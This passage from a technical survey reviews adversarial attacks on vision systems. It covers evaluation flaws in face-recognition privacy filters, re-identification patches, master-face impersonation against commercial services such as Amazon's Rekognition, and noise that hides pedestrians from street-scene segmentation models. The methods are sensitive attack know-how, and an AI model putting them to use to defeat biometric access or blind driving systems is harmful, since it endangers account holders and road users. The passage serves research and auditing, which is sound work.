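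An attacker can make the momentum attack less sensitive to the grid by computing a coarse pattern of 64 by 64 values and enlarging it to cover the photograph. With this change, the loss from a half-step shift fell from 30.0 points to 1.2, and the loss from alignment fell from 18.6 to 7.6. The attack's success on whole photographs also fell, from 59.3% to 42.9%, so an attacker who looked only at the usual test would reject the change.

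An attack can also seem to transfer between networks better than it does if both networks receive photographs resized to the same grid. FaceNet takes images 160 pixels wide, so it samples a whole photograph at different points from the other three recognizers. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made FaceNet use the others' grid, the momentum attack's loss from alignment grew from 9.5 points to 28.5.

### Thresholds copied from paper to paper

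Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four match thresholds, one for each recognizer. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the numbers to the July 2021 code of Adv-Makeup, the method that used pre-aligned faces. The code of seven later methods contains the same numbers to six decimal places. The Adv-Makeup code labels them as thresholds for a false accept rate of 1%, but no paper explains how they were calculated.

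The table gives the false accept rates that these thresholds produce on 500 unaltered FFHQ photographs, which form 124,750 pairs.

| Recognizer | Copied threshold | Correct threshold for whole photographs | False accepts, whole photographs | False accepts, aligned crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
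| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.4% | 0.8% |

The copied thresholds are roughly right for aligned faces. They are too low for whole photographs, because pictures of different people often share a background and framing that make their embeddings more similar. FFHQ has no identity labels, so a few pairs could show the same person. A second test used one photograph each of 500 people from CelebA-HQ, which does have identity labels. The copied thresholds gave false accept rates of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops.

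A threshold that is too low makes dodging look less successful than it is and impersonation more successful. Suppose five altered photographs have similarities of 0.25, 0.33, 0.37, 0.45 and 0.50 to the user, and 0.45, 0.38, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.20 to the target. The correct threshold is 0.40, but the researchers use 0.30. At 0.30, only the first photograph fails to match the user, while the first three match the target, so dodging scores 20% and impersonation 60%. At 0.40, the first three fail to match the user and only the first matches the target, so dodging scores 60% and impersonation 20%.

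For most dodging attacks, the low threshold therefore hides part of the error from using whole photographs. The momentum attack seemed to lose 19.3 points after alignment with the copied thresholds, but it lost 30.5 with the correct ones. Impersonation has no such offsetting error, and most of the audited papers present impersonation rates as their main results.

### AMT-GAN and DiffAM rescored

Parlayıcı and colleagues ran two of the published impersonation filters themselves and scored the images with both the copied thresholds and the correct ones. On whole photographs, using the correct thresholds lowered AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%.

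Once the thresholds were correct, alignment did not measurably lower either filter's impersonation rate. AMT-GAN's rate fell by 1.3 points, within the margin of error, and DiffAM's rose by 8.1 points, almost entirely on MobileFace. The evidence that scoring on whole photographs overstates success therefore applies only to dodging. The evidence that published impersonation rates are too high comes from correcting the thresholds.

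The size of the correction is less certain because the auditors' images were much weaker than the published ones. *DiffAM* claims strong attacks on unfamiliar recognizers and commercial services. The audit quotes its published average as 75.79%, more than twice the 31.6% that the auditors obtained with the same thresholds. DiffAM's own scoring program gave 30.8% on the auditors' images, so the difference must come from how they generated the images, not how they scored them.

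The published figure is an average over five makeup styles, while the released settings use only one. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran all five for one target, the average rose from 33.8% to 40.0%, which closed only 15% of the gap. They could not explain the rest. On some recognizers, success varied widely with the makeup style, from 49% to 81% on IRSE50.

It would therefore be wrong to treat half of DiffAM's published rate as its true rate. If the original images resembled their targets more closely, many would pass the higher threshold too, and the correction would be smaller. The same caution applies to AMT-GAN, for which Shamshad and colleagues measured 52.8%.

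### Measuring the gap without a threshold

An attack's success rate can be a very poor measure of how much the attack weakens when the face detector changes. In the tests by Croft and colleagues, LowKey computed its changes with the MTCNN detector. When the system used the Dlib detector instead, the average similarity between altered and original photographs rose from −0.58 to 0.56, yet the dodging rate fell only from 100% to 96%. With OpenCV's detector, the similarity rose less, to 0.39, but the dodging rate fell to 66%. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector, and the one for Dlib was probably much higher.

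Parlayıcı and colleagues propose a measure that avoids thresholds. For a front end with threshold $\tau$, let $c$ be the similarity between the altered photograph and the original. The margin $\tau - c$ is positive when dodging succeeds. Moving from whole photographs to aligned crops changes the margin by

$$(\tau_{\text{aligned}} - \tau_{\text{whole}}) - (c_{\text{aligned}} - c_{\text{whole}})$$

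An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself under both front ends, so its margin changes only by the first bracket. Subtracting that bracket leaves the effect on the attack:

$$\Delta\cos = c_{\text{whole}} - c_{\text{aligned}}$$

If the similarity is 0.10 for the whole photograph and 0.25 after alignment, the result is −0.15 regardless of the thresholds. A negative value means the usual test overstates dodging.

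$\Delta\cos$ is much steadier than the difference in success rates. With budgets from 8 to 32, the momentum attack's loss of success after alignment ranged from 2.7 to 22.2 points, while $\Delta\cos$ stayed between −0.028 and −0.037. The loss was small at a budget of 8 because the attack succeeded on only 3.2% of whole photographs to begin with. At 32, it succeeded on 96.3%, and most images had similarities far enough below the threshold to stay below it after alignment.

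The gap is also larger on newer recognizers. The next table compares the four usual recognizers with three that neither attack used as a surrogate.

| Attack | $\Delta\cos$, four usual recognizers | $\Delta\cos$, three newer ones | Dodging on the newer ones, whole | Dodging on the newer ones, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | −0.109 | −0.239 | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| SSM-Attack | −0.013 | −0.142 | 75.5% | 35.1% |

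SSM-Attack's average of −0.013 hides a difference between recognizers. On MobileFace, alignment made the altered photographs less similar to their originals (+0.136), while the other three recognizers averaged −0.063. Parlayıcı and colleagues can explain only part of this difference.

A user can't tell from the measure whether she is protected. A 0.1 rise in similarity matters if it takes her photograph over the match threshold, but makes no practical difference if the photograph stays well below it.

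### Optimizing through the alignment step

To fix this, the software computes the changes on the image that the recognizer will receive. It aligns the altered photograph before passing it to the surrogate. Shifting, rotating and scaling have gradients, so the software can trace the loss back through them to the pixels of the full photograph. It can't do this for the landmark detector, so it moves the landmarks randomly by about 1.5 pixels to allow for errors. On about half the steps, it skips alignment and passes the whole photograph, in case an operator doesn't align faces.

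On aligned FFHQ faces, this raised the momentum attack's dodging rate from 24.4% to 74.6% and SSM-Attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%. Randomly rescaling the photograph without aligning it gave SSM-Attack about half that gain. Croft and colleagues used a similar method, with random resizing and crops from several detectors, and raised LowKey's success against OpenCV crops from 66% to 90%.

Parlayıcı and colleagues also sent 99 photographs to Face++, which prepares the faces itself. The laboratory columns give results on IR152.

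| Attack | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, aligned crop | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% |
| Momentum with the remedy | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% |
| SSM-Attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| SSM-Attack with the remedy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% |

The aligned test predicted the Face++ results much better than the whole-photograph test did. Face++ also uses a different recognizer, which could have lowered the rates by itself, but the gain from the remedy was measured on the same photographs and the same service.

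The remedy works less well on the three newer recognizers, where the momentum attack's average success rate rose from 1.9% to only 47.3%, so it still failed on more than half the aligned faces. Using the whole photograph on half the steps also weakens the attack on aligned faces. In a separate test on two of these recognizers, a version that always aligned did 12 to 15 points better on such faces, so a user who expects every operator to align would do better with that version.

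LowKey optimized through alignment in 2021, and Parlayıcı and colleagues credit it with the idea. TIP-IM aligned faces in its evaluation the same year, but the later methods in the survey whose evaluation front ends are known omitted the alignment step.

### The filter that the usual test understates

TIP-IM dodges recognition more often on aligned faces than on whole photographs. It computes its changes on an aligned crop 112 pixels wide and pastes them back into the photograph. A system that aligns the photograph again samples those changes at nearly the original points and scale. The usual test shrinks the whole photograph instead, so Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted beforehand that TIP-IM would lose protection under it. TIP-IM dodged recognition in 17.8% of cases on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned crops, so the usual test understated its protection by 25.2 points (calculated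 from unrounded rates). The rate was higher on aligned crops for all four recognizers.

Whether attacks are scored on whole photographs or aligned crops can change which one looks better. In a comparable run, the momentum attack succeeded on 60.2% of whole photographs, far more than TIP-IM, but on 38.3% of aligned crops, slightly fewer than TIP-IM. TIP-IM also had a smaller perturbation budget, 12 compared with 16 for the momentum attack. With equal budgets, $\Delta\cos$ was +0.184 for TIP-IM and −0.046 for the momentum attack.

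The auditors' version of TIP-IM used different targets, surrogates and loss scaling from the original, so its 42.9% is weak evidence about the protection rate of over 95% that TIP-IM's developers reported. The direction of the error follows from where TIP-IM computes its changes and should not depend on those settings. Later papers that tested TIP-IM on whole photographs have probably ranked it too low.

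### Other photographs of the same person

All the dodging rates so far in this audit come from comparing an altered photograph with its own original, as Zhou and colleagues did. Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated the test on 142 people from CelebA-HQ, using one to nine other photographs of each person. They counted a dodge only if the altered photograph matched none of those.

| Attack | Compared with | Whole photograph | Aligned crop |
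|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | its original | 74.7% | 37.2% |
| Momentum | other photographs | 92.1% | 64.6% |
| SSM-Attack | its original | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| SSM-Attack | other photographs | 100.0% | 96.0% |

Dodging succeeded more often against other photographs of the same person, even though the altered image had to avoid matching up to nine of them. Different photographs of one person are less similar to begin with. The threshold was also higher, because each extra stored photograph gives a stranger another chance to match. On whole photographs with IR152, keeping the false accept rate at 1% required a threshold of 0.228 for one stored photograph and 0.322 for nine.

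Alignment still lowered the dodging rate, by 27.5 points for the momentum attack. SSM-Attack's loss looks small because its dodging rate started at 100%. At a false accept rate of 10%, its dodging rate fell from 98.2% on whole photographs to 87.1% on aligned crops.

Croft and colleagues compared each altered photograph with its original and with nine other photographs of the same person, and their similarity scores help explain how the choice of reference affects the result. In one failed attack, the altered photograph had a similarity of 0.99 to its original and an average of 0.47 to the others, so 0.47 is roughly the normal similarity between two photographs of the same person in their data. If an attack changes only how closely an image resembles its original, its similarity to the others should be about 0.47 times its similarity to the original.

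The measured values are close to the rule's predictions. When LowKey and the recognizer both used MTCNN, the average similarity was −0.58 to the original and −0.25 to the others, where the rule predicts −0.27. With OpenCV crops, the averages were 0.39 and 0.18, which match the rule after rounding. Comparing an altered photograph with its original therefore overstates its distance from the person when an attack works very well and understates it when the attack works only partly. With a threshold of 0.3, the OpenCV average would count as a match with the original but not with the others.

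Dodging rates measured against other photographs also include the recognizer's ordinary mistakes. The audit compared each altered photograph only with pictures of the same person, so these rates don't measure dodging in a search through a gallery of many people.

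## Searching a gallery: re-identification patches and master faces

A gallery search ranks every stored picture by its similarity to a query picture. To dodge the search, a person has to push all her stored pictures down the ranking, because a single one near the top can identify her. An impersonator needs only one picture of the victim near the top, but it has to rank above everyone else's pictures, including the impersonator's own.

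An attacker can't optimize a rank directly. It changes in whole steps, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves it the same and gives no gradient to follow. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, use distances between embeddings instead. Let $q'$ be the altered query, $X$ the gallery, $R$ the attacker's own stored pictures and $v$ a picture of the victim. With $d$ as the distance, their losses become

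$$\text{dodging:} \;\; \min_{q'} \sum_{r \in R} \sum_{x \in X} \max\left(0, \, d(q', x) - d(q', r)\right)$$

$$\text{impersonation:} \;\; \min_{q'} \sum_{x \in X} \max\left(0, \, d(q', v) - d(q', x)\right)$$

Each term falls to zero once its two pictures are in the order that the attacker wants.

They also altered stored pictures instead of queries, as a seller might to move a product up or down in an image search. In one test on small pictures of clothing, with a budget of 77, an altered picture rose from about the middle of the ranking to the top 1% for a single query. For ten random queries at once, it reached only the top 23% on average. Lowering a picture from the top 1% worked equally well for one query and for ten, and left it 95% of the way down the ranking. The ten queries in the lowering test all resembled the picture, so moving it away from one probably moved it away from the rest.

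### Measuring success in a search

Person re-identification, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) defines it, means finding out whether the person in a query has appeared at another place or time, usually on a different camera. Researchers often report how frequently the first result shows the right person. They also report mean average precision, or mAP, which takes all the stored pictures of that person into account. If her $n$ pictures have ranks $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_n$, the average precision for the query is

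$$AP = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{k}{r_k}$$

and mAP is the mean over all queries. Three pictures at ranks 1, 2 and 5 give 0.87. If the last two drop to ranks 500 and 600, the average precision falls to 0.34, but the first result still identifies her.

A large drop in mAP therefore doesn't always mean the dodge succeeded. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) still uses the drop in mAP across several models as the attack's success rate. By that measure, the attack in the example would score 61%.

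### Patches made in a single pass

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* trains a network to produce a patch from a picture of the attacker and, for impersonation, a picture of the target. Once trained, the network needs no new optimization for each target. For dodging, the loss is simply the similarity to the attacker. For impersonation, it combines a pull towards the target with a push away from the attacker:

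$$L = (1 - c_t) + 0.5 \, \max(0, \, c_s - c_t + 0.3)$$

Here $c_t$ and $c_s$ are the patched picture's cosine similarities to the target and the attacker. The brackets in the published formula seem misplaced, so the formula above is the usual form of this kind of loss. The loss stops pushing once $c_t$ exceeds $c_s$ by 0.3. On FaceNet, the average patched picture fell well short of that margin and was still more similar to the attacker than to the target.

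The dodging tests used Market-1501, a dataset of pedestrian images from six cameras. The researchers trained the patch generator against OSNet, a small re-identification network, and then tested the patches on a ResNet-50 that the generator had not attacked during training.

| Patch | OSNet: mAP | OSNet: first result correct | ResNet-50: mAP | ResNet-50: first result correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
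| None | 90% | 100% | 72% | 97% |
| Random | 75% | 98% | 68% | 96% |
| Computed | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Computed, natural-looking | 5% | 9.2% | 43% | 87% |

The unrestricted patch worked almost perfectly on both networks. The natural-looking patch, made with an image generator, cut ResNet-50's mAP by 29 points, but the first result was still correct in 87% of searches. Shrinking the patch to a third of its size weakened the attack, raising mAP from 0.3% to as much as 60%.

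The black-box test was fairly easy for the attacker because ResNet-50 and OSNet shared the same training images and losses and differed only in architecture. On DukeMTMC-reID, a second pedestrian dataset, mAP also fell to 0.3%.

The impersonation tests used faces from CelebA-HQ and counted an attempt as successful when its similarity to the target exceeded a threshold. Attempts succeeded 27% of the time on FaceNet and 54% on a ResNet50. The study describes its method as slightly weaker than earlier ones, but its comparison lists lower success rates for adversarial glasses (9.1%) and an adversarial hat (4.7%).

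Impersonation looks much harder than dodging in these results, but the two tests used different pictures, networks and measures, so the comparison isn't conclusive. In a search, the attacker's own stored picture could also easily rank above the target's.

### The same pattern in every picture

In the 2026 study, the patch is on the query image, but a person who wears a patch in the street also appears with it in the stored pictures from other cameras. The study's activation maps suggest that the network responds almost entirely to the patch, so two pictures with the same patch might well match.

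Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) designed printed clothing patterns for this situation in *advPattern*. They assumed full access to the model and collected pictures of the wearer from each camera's position. For dodging, they optimized a single pattern to make the wearer's pictures from different cameras as dissimilar as possible, even though the pattern appears in all of them. For impersonation, they also optimized it to increase each picture's similarity to the target.

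They define impersonation more strictly than most face recognition researchers do. The target has to appear among the first $K$ results and the wearer's own pictures have to rank below those results, so a successful impersonation is always also a successful dodge. But these two requirements conflict, because moving the wearer's pictures from two cameras towards the same target can make them match each other again. The same can happen with a privacy filter that reuses one target.

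Wang and colleagues tested dodging and impersonation on the same two models, with patterns added to image files. Without a pattern, the wearer's own picture came first in 87.9% of searches on model A and 84.7% on model B. Patterns designed only for dodging lowered these rates to 4.2% and 10.4% on pictures not used to compute them. The table gives the impersonation results. Some targets came from the same campus cameras as the wearers, and others from Market-1501.

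| Model | Source of target | Target ranked first | Wearer ranked first | Someone else ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Campus | 74.4% | 19.4% | 6.2% |
| B | Campus | 78.4% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
| A | Market-1501 | 55.8% | 14.1% | 30.1% |
| B | Market-1501 | 68.7% | 28.4% | 2.9% |

Dodging succeeded in 90% to 96% of searches and impersonation in 56% to 78%. This is a better comparison than the 2026 study allows. The wearer ranked first more often during impersonation than during dodging, as expected if the two parts of the goal conflict. In three of the four rows, when impersonation failed, the search usually identified the wearer.

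The team then printed the patterns for five people, who stood at 14 positions roughly 4 to 10 meters from a camera. The wearer ranked first in 27.1% of searches in the dodging test, and the target ranked first in 47.1% in the impersonation test. The two rates can't be compared because the team tested dodging on model A and impersonation on model B. Every rate for a single position is a multiple of 20%, so the results probably depended on which of the five people stood there, and the 100 searches at each position are closer to five independent trials.

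### Impersonation without a chosen victim

A master face is a face image meant to match as many enrolled people as possible, much as a master key opens many locks. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) took the word "wolf" from biometrics, where it means someone who is unusually good at passing for other people. For a recognizer $f$ with a cosine threshold $\tau$, the attacker looks for the face

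$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; \left| \{ v \in D : \cos(f(x), f(v)) > \tau \} \right|$$

where $D$ is a collection of photographs of different people. She doesn't need a photograph of any victim and doesn't care whose account the face opens.

This is impersonation because the system accepts her as an enrolled person, but it isn't targeted because she hasn't chosen that person in advance. The two terms are therefore not synonyms, although many researchers use them that way. A master face isn't a dodging attack, because a computer-generated face has no true identity to hide.

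An early paper, *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), reported single faces that matched over 20% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. An extended version, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), reported a 3D face that matched over 32% of a smaller collection.

Published master faces did not work on newer recognizers. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested them on six such recognizers, with larger collections of photographs. At a false accept rate of 0.001, a master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, about as many as an ordinary stranger's face would. They concluded that the earlier attacks had succeeded because researchers optimized the faces for the same older recognizers they tested them on.

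In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggest that master faces come from dense areas of the embedding space, where many people lie close together. A short calculation supports this. If everyone's embedding were at right angles to everyone else's, the squares of a face's cosine similarities to all these people would add up to at most 1. With a threshold of 0.2313, each match would contribute at least 0.0535, so no face could match more than 18 people, however large the collection. A master face can match a fifth of a large collection only if many people's embeddings are much closer together than that. Terhörst and colleagues point out that the earlier master faces mostly looked very old or very young, which suggests that the older recognizers separated those age groups poorly.

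### Master faces for a commercial service

In 2026, *Casting the Net!* presented a way to make master faces useful against modern recognizers. The attacker first finds out which commercial service a system uses, which is often public information, and then buys access to the same service. She can compare her own photographs on it but can't see the score for anyone enrolled in the system she wants to enter. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* describes three steps:

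1. She asks the service to compare every pair in a small set of faces. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the unknown embeddings, their similarities form $S = A^T A$. She can compute another matrix $L$ with $S = L^T L$, and $L$ must equal $A$ apart from a rotation or reflection. This preserves all angles, so she knows how the faces lie relative to each other. Comparing other photographs with this set places them in the same space.
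2. She looks for a few points that together match as many people as possible. The software groups the embeddings of 93,431 people into clusters and takes the cluster centers as candidates. It picks the center that matches the most people, then repeatedly adds the one that matches the most people not yet included.
3. She reconstructs a face image for each chosen point.

The comparisons in the first step cost about $100 for Amazon's Rekognition service. The resulting faces looked like white men, but they also matched women and people who were not white.

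The study compares these faces with an impostor who submits photographs of random people. At a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, it reports that master faces succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often within 5 to 30 attempts, although its appendix gives 8.27 for one ArcFace result. The table gives absolute rates on Labeled Faces in the Wild for Amazon's service and ElasticFace, an openly available recognizer.

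| Recognizer | Attempts | Ordinary impostor | Master faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.17 |
| ElasticFace | 10 | 0.109% | 0.550% | 5.05 |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% | 5.18 |
| Amazon | 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.92 |
| Amazon | 10 | 0.098% | 0.199% | 2.03 |
| Amazon | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.78 |

Even at the largest ratio in the table, the attacker's chance of success is small. Five random photographs would unlock about 5 accounts in 10,000, and eight times that rate is about 44 in 10,000. An attacker with five tries at one ElasticFace account would succeed less than 0.5% of the time. On Amazon's service, she would succeed on about one account in 700.

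Such rates matter more to someone who can try thousands of accounts, or who faces a gallery in which any match opens the door. If the master faces match a random person with probability $\rho$, the chance of at least one match among $N$ enrolled people is

$$1 - (1 - \rho)^N$$

For Amazon's service with 1,000 enrolled people and five attempts, the chance of success works out to 76% for master faces and 39% for an ordinary impostor. An operator with a gallery of that size should use a stricter threshold. At a false accept rate of 1 in 100,000, the chances fall to 37% and 7%. The rates behind these last two figures are very uncertain because they come from few matches. On the study's other test collection, the corresponding success rate of 0.014% is one or two people out of 10,572.

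Master faces usually worked better when the attacker bought access to Amazon's service and used its scores to make them. Faces computed on a different recognizer succeeded against the service in 0.039% of cases within five attempts, slightly less often than random photographs. With 30 attempts they succeeded in 0.468% of cases, compared with 0.817% for the faces made with the service's scores. On the other test collection, however, the faces from the different recognizer did slightly better within five attempts (0.189% against 0.158%).

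The researchers used the settings that gave the best results, so an attacker who had to guess them might do worse. They also submitted image files and did not attack any live system. A camera-based system would require a print, screen or mask, which a spoof check might catch. Nguyen and colleagues found that their earlier master faces generally still matched in simulated presentations to a camera, but that doesn't show whether the new ones would pass a spoof check. A service could make the first step harder by adding random noise to its similarity scores, a defense that the 2026 study proposed but did not test.

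## Segmentation: hiding or replacing chosen objects

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attacker can try to change some labels and leave the rest alone. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) computed a single noise pattern that hides pedestrians in many street scenes. The attacker adds the same noise to every image, so she doesn't need to know in advance what the camera will capture.

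### Two kinds of target

Metzen and colleagues tried two targets. A static target is one fixed label map that the model should produce for every image. An attacker could use it against a fixed surveillance camera, so that the model keeps reporting an empty jewelry shop during a burglary. They tested a harder case, making the model output the label map of one particular street scene whatever the image showed.

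To build a dynamic target, the attacker takes the model's prediction for each image and replaces the label of every pedestrian pixel with that of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel. All other pixels keep their predicted labels, so that a person watching the output sees nothing odd. Although its purpose is dodging, this is a targeted attack because the attacker prescribes a label for every pixel.

Let $H$ be the pixels to hide, $B$ the background pixels, $N$ the total number of pixels, and $J_i(x', t_i)$ the cross-entropy loss at pixel $i$ for its prescribed label $t_i$. The software minimizes

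$$J_\omega = \frac{1}{N}\left( \omega \sum_{i \in H} J_i(x', t_i) + (1 - \omega) \sum_{i \in B} J_i(x', t_i) \right)$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how much hiding counts compared with keeping the background. If pedestrians fill 1% of an image, equal weights make the background as a whole count 99 times as much as the pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues preferred a value of 0.9999, which makes the pedestrians count about 101 times as much as the background.

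A change to the noise may also bring one pixel closer to its prescribed label while moving another further away. The software therefore ignores any pixel that already has its prescribed label with a confidence above 0.75. To find noise that works on many images, it averages the gradient over all the training images at each step.

### How many pixels changed

The model was FCN-8s, an early segmentation network. Metzen and colleagues computed the noise on training images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested it on 500 others. The table gives the test results.

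| Budget | Static target: pixels with the prescribed label | Dynamic target: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic target: background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The rates for the static target somewhat overstate the attack's success. Most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings or sky at the top, so many pixels would match the false scene without any attack.

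The weight strongly affected the dynamic attack. With a budget of 10 and equal weights, the noise hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels and kept 96% of the background. With a weight of 0.9, it hid 70% and kept 94%, and with a weight of 0.9999, it hid 92% and kept 86%, as shown in the table.

An attack that preserves 86% of the background can still be noticeable. If pedestrians fill 1% of the image, the 14% of the background that changes covers about fourteen times their area. Metzen and colleagues admit that the altered segmentation looks patchy and would probably make a careful observer suspicious.

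The same noise also worked on CamVid, another collection of street scenes, where it hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and kept 79.6% of the background. On a different network, PSPNet, the noise for the static target transferred only as an untargeted attack, as often happens with image classifiers. It lowered the overlap between the prediction and the correct labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap with the false scene was only 9.5%.

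### Hiding and preserving are separate demands

For example, a model might label an image of four pixels in a row as road, pedestrian, pedestrian and car. The dynamic target replaces each pedestrian label with the nearest other label, giving road, road, car, car. The table gives scores for four possible outputs.

| Output after the attack | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels kept | Pixels with the prescribed label |
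|---|---|---|---|
| road, road, car, car | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| sky, sky, sky, sky | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| road, pedestrian, pedestrian, car | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| road, sky, tree, car | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

Hiding the pedestrian and preserving the background need separate rates. An attack that turns everything into sky hides the pedestrian perfectly but ruins the scene, while an attack that does nothing preserves the background perfectly but leaves the pedestrian fully visible. A single rate for prescribed labels gives both outputs the same score.

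Metzen and colleagues use a targeted loss, but they score hiding as dodging, counting a pedestrian pixel as hidden if it takes any other label. The last output would therefore score 100% on both of their measures.

These rates are percentages of pixels rather than of pedestrians. If 92% of pedestrian pixels disappear, the attack may have erased 92 of 100 equally large pedestrians and left eight untouched, or it may have left a few scattered pixels of each. An emergency braking system might still react to the eight whole pedestrians but ignore the scattered pixels.

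### Noise for one image at a time

Hiding a class is easier when the noise has to work on only one image. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) computed separate noise for each Cityscapes image. The attack replaced pedestrians with the nearest other label, as in the dynamic target, and weighted all pixels equally. With a noise budget of about 10, it hid over 85% of pedestrian pixels and kept over 97% of the background.

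With equal weights, the shared noise hid only 41%. The two studies used differently trained versions of the network and different numbers of steps, but most of the gap probably comes from sharing one pattern among all images. Metzen and colleagues found that noise computed for a single image achieved both goals almost perfectly.

Fischer and colleagues then limited the noise to the pedestrians. The predicted labels for the background changed less, and with strong enough noise the model still missed most pedestrian pixels. This case is more relevant to someone who controls only her own clothes, although the researchers did not print the noise or test it in front of a camera.

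### Making objects vanish, appear or move

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, trained a network to generate noise for each new image, with a budget of 10. They tried three attacks on people and riders in street scenes:

- To make a person vanish, they gave each of the person's pixels the label that the model had ranked second.
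- To make a person appear, they prescribed the label "person" for a shape taken from elsewhere.
- To move a person, they combined the two.

The table gives the share of chosen pixels whose labels changed as intended, followed by the share of other pixels that kept their labels. The attack again targeted FCN-8s, trained separately on each of three street-scene datasets.

| Collection | Vanish | Appear | Move |
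|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
| Mapillary | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Inserting a person worked better than removing one on all three collections. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because an inserted person doesn't have to fit the surroundings. Another likely reason is that an insertion needs only one label for the whole shape, while a removal may need road, car and building labels in different places. Moving a person was the hardest because the removal and the insertion both have to succeed within the same budget.

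Adding a false pedestrian resembles impersonation, and removing a real one resembles dodging, but both attacks prescribe a label for every pixel. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that impersonation is easier than dodging, although it may seem to at first. An attacker who only wanted the person to disappear could accept any label other than pedestrian for those pixels, which would make the task easier.

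When Chen and colleagues trained the vanishing attack's generator on one collection and attacked a network trained on another, the attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the chosen pixels. Their generator was about fifty times larger than the one used for the table, so these rates are not comparable with the 67% to 75% above. All the networks had the same architecture, which made this an easier test than transferring from FCN-8s to PSPNet.

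Chen and colleagues tested transfer between architectures only on two versions of another network, DeepLabV3+, which differed in the part that extracts features. Vanishing attacks trained on the smaller version scored 84.4% on that version and 89.2% on the larger one. Attacks trained on the larger version also scored higher on the larger one, so it was evidently easier to attack. They call this score "overall success" without defining it. If it includes background pixels, it partly reflects labels that the attack left unchanged.

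### Newer networks and other goals

Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) also tested attacks with both goals in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, a study of training methods. They redrew training photographs in the style of paintings, often with a different style in each patch, to make the networks rely more on shape and less on texture. They trained DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, and SegFormer, a transformer, and attacked both with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The targeted version pushed each pixel's prediction toward the label the network rated least likely.

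SegFormer resisted the untargeted attack better than the targeted one. After training on redrawn images, it kept about 80% of its normal accuracy under the untargeted attack, almost regardless of the attack budget. Under the targeted attack, even the best version kept only about 70%. The two attacks affected DeepLabV3+ in much the same way. Training on redrawn images generally helped both networks against both attacks, and DeepLabV3+ did best when only a quarter or half of each image was redrawn.

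Hamscher and colleagues scored the targeted attack as if it were a dodging attack, by measuring how many pixels still had the correct label. A pixel that changed from road to sky counted as damage even if its target was "train", so their results don't show that SegFormer is easy to steer towards a chosen label.

Targeted attacks may have done more damage because of the gradients of the cross-entropy loss, which also differ between targeted and untargeted attacks in image classification. Pixels with a confident, correct label hardly affect the single step of an untargeted attack, but they count almost fully when the target is the least likely label. This does not explain why SegFormer's accuracy rose again with larger budgets under the targeted attack, which probably happened because one long step overshot.

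*SwitchPatch*, a physical attack from 2025, assigns a different false label map to each of several triggers, so the attacker can change goals without making a new pattern. It weights the loss by region, as Metzen and colleagues did, but much more evenly, with 0.9 for the target region and 0.2 for the rest.

Researchers who study backdoors have a useful way to sort these goals. A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants during training, for example by uploading poisoned images and annotations, as *ConSeg* (2025) describes. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) distinguishes attacks by what the model mistakes for what:

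| Change | Example | Nearest equivalent in face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Object to background | a vehicle becomes road | dodging |
| Object to object | a pedestrian becomes a vehicle | impersonation |
| Background to object | a vehicle appears on an empty road | impersonation without an impersonator |
| Background to background | a sidewalk becomes road | none |

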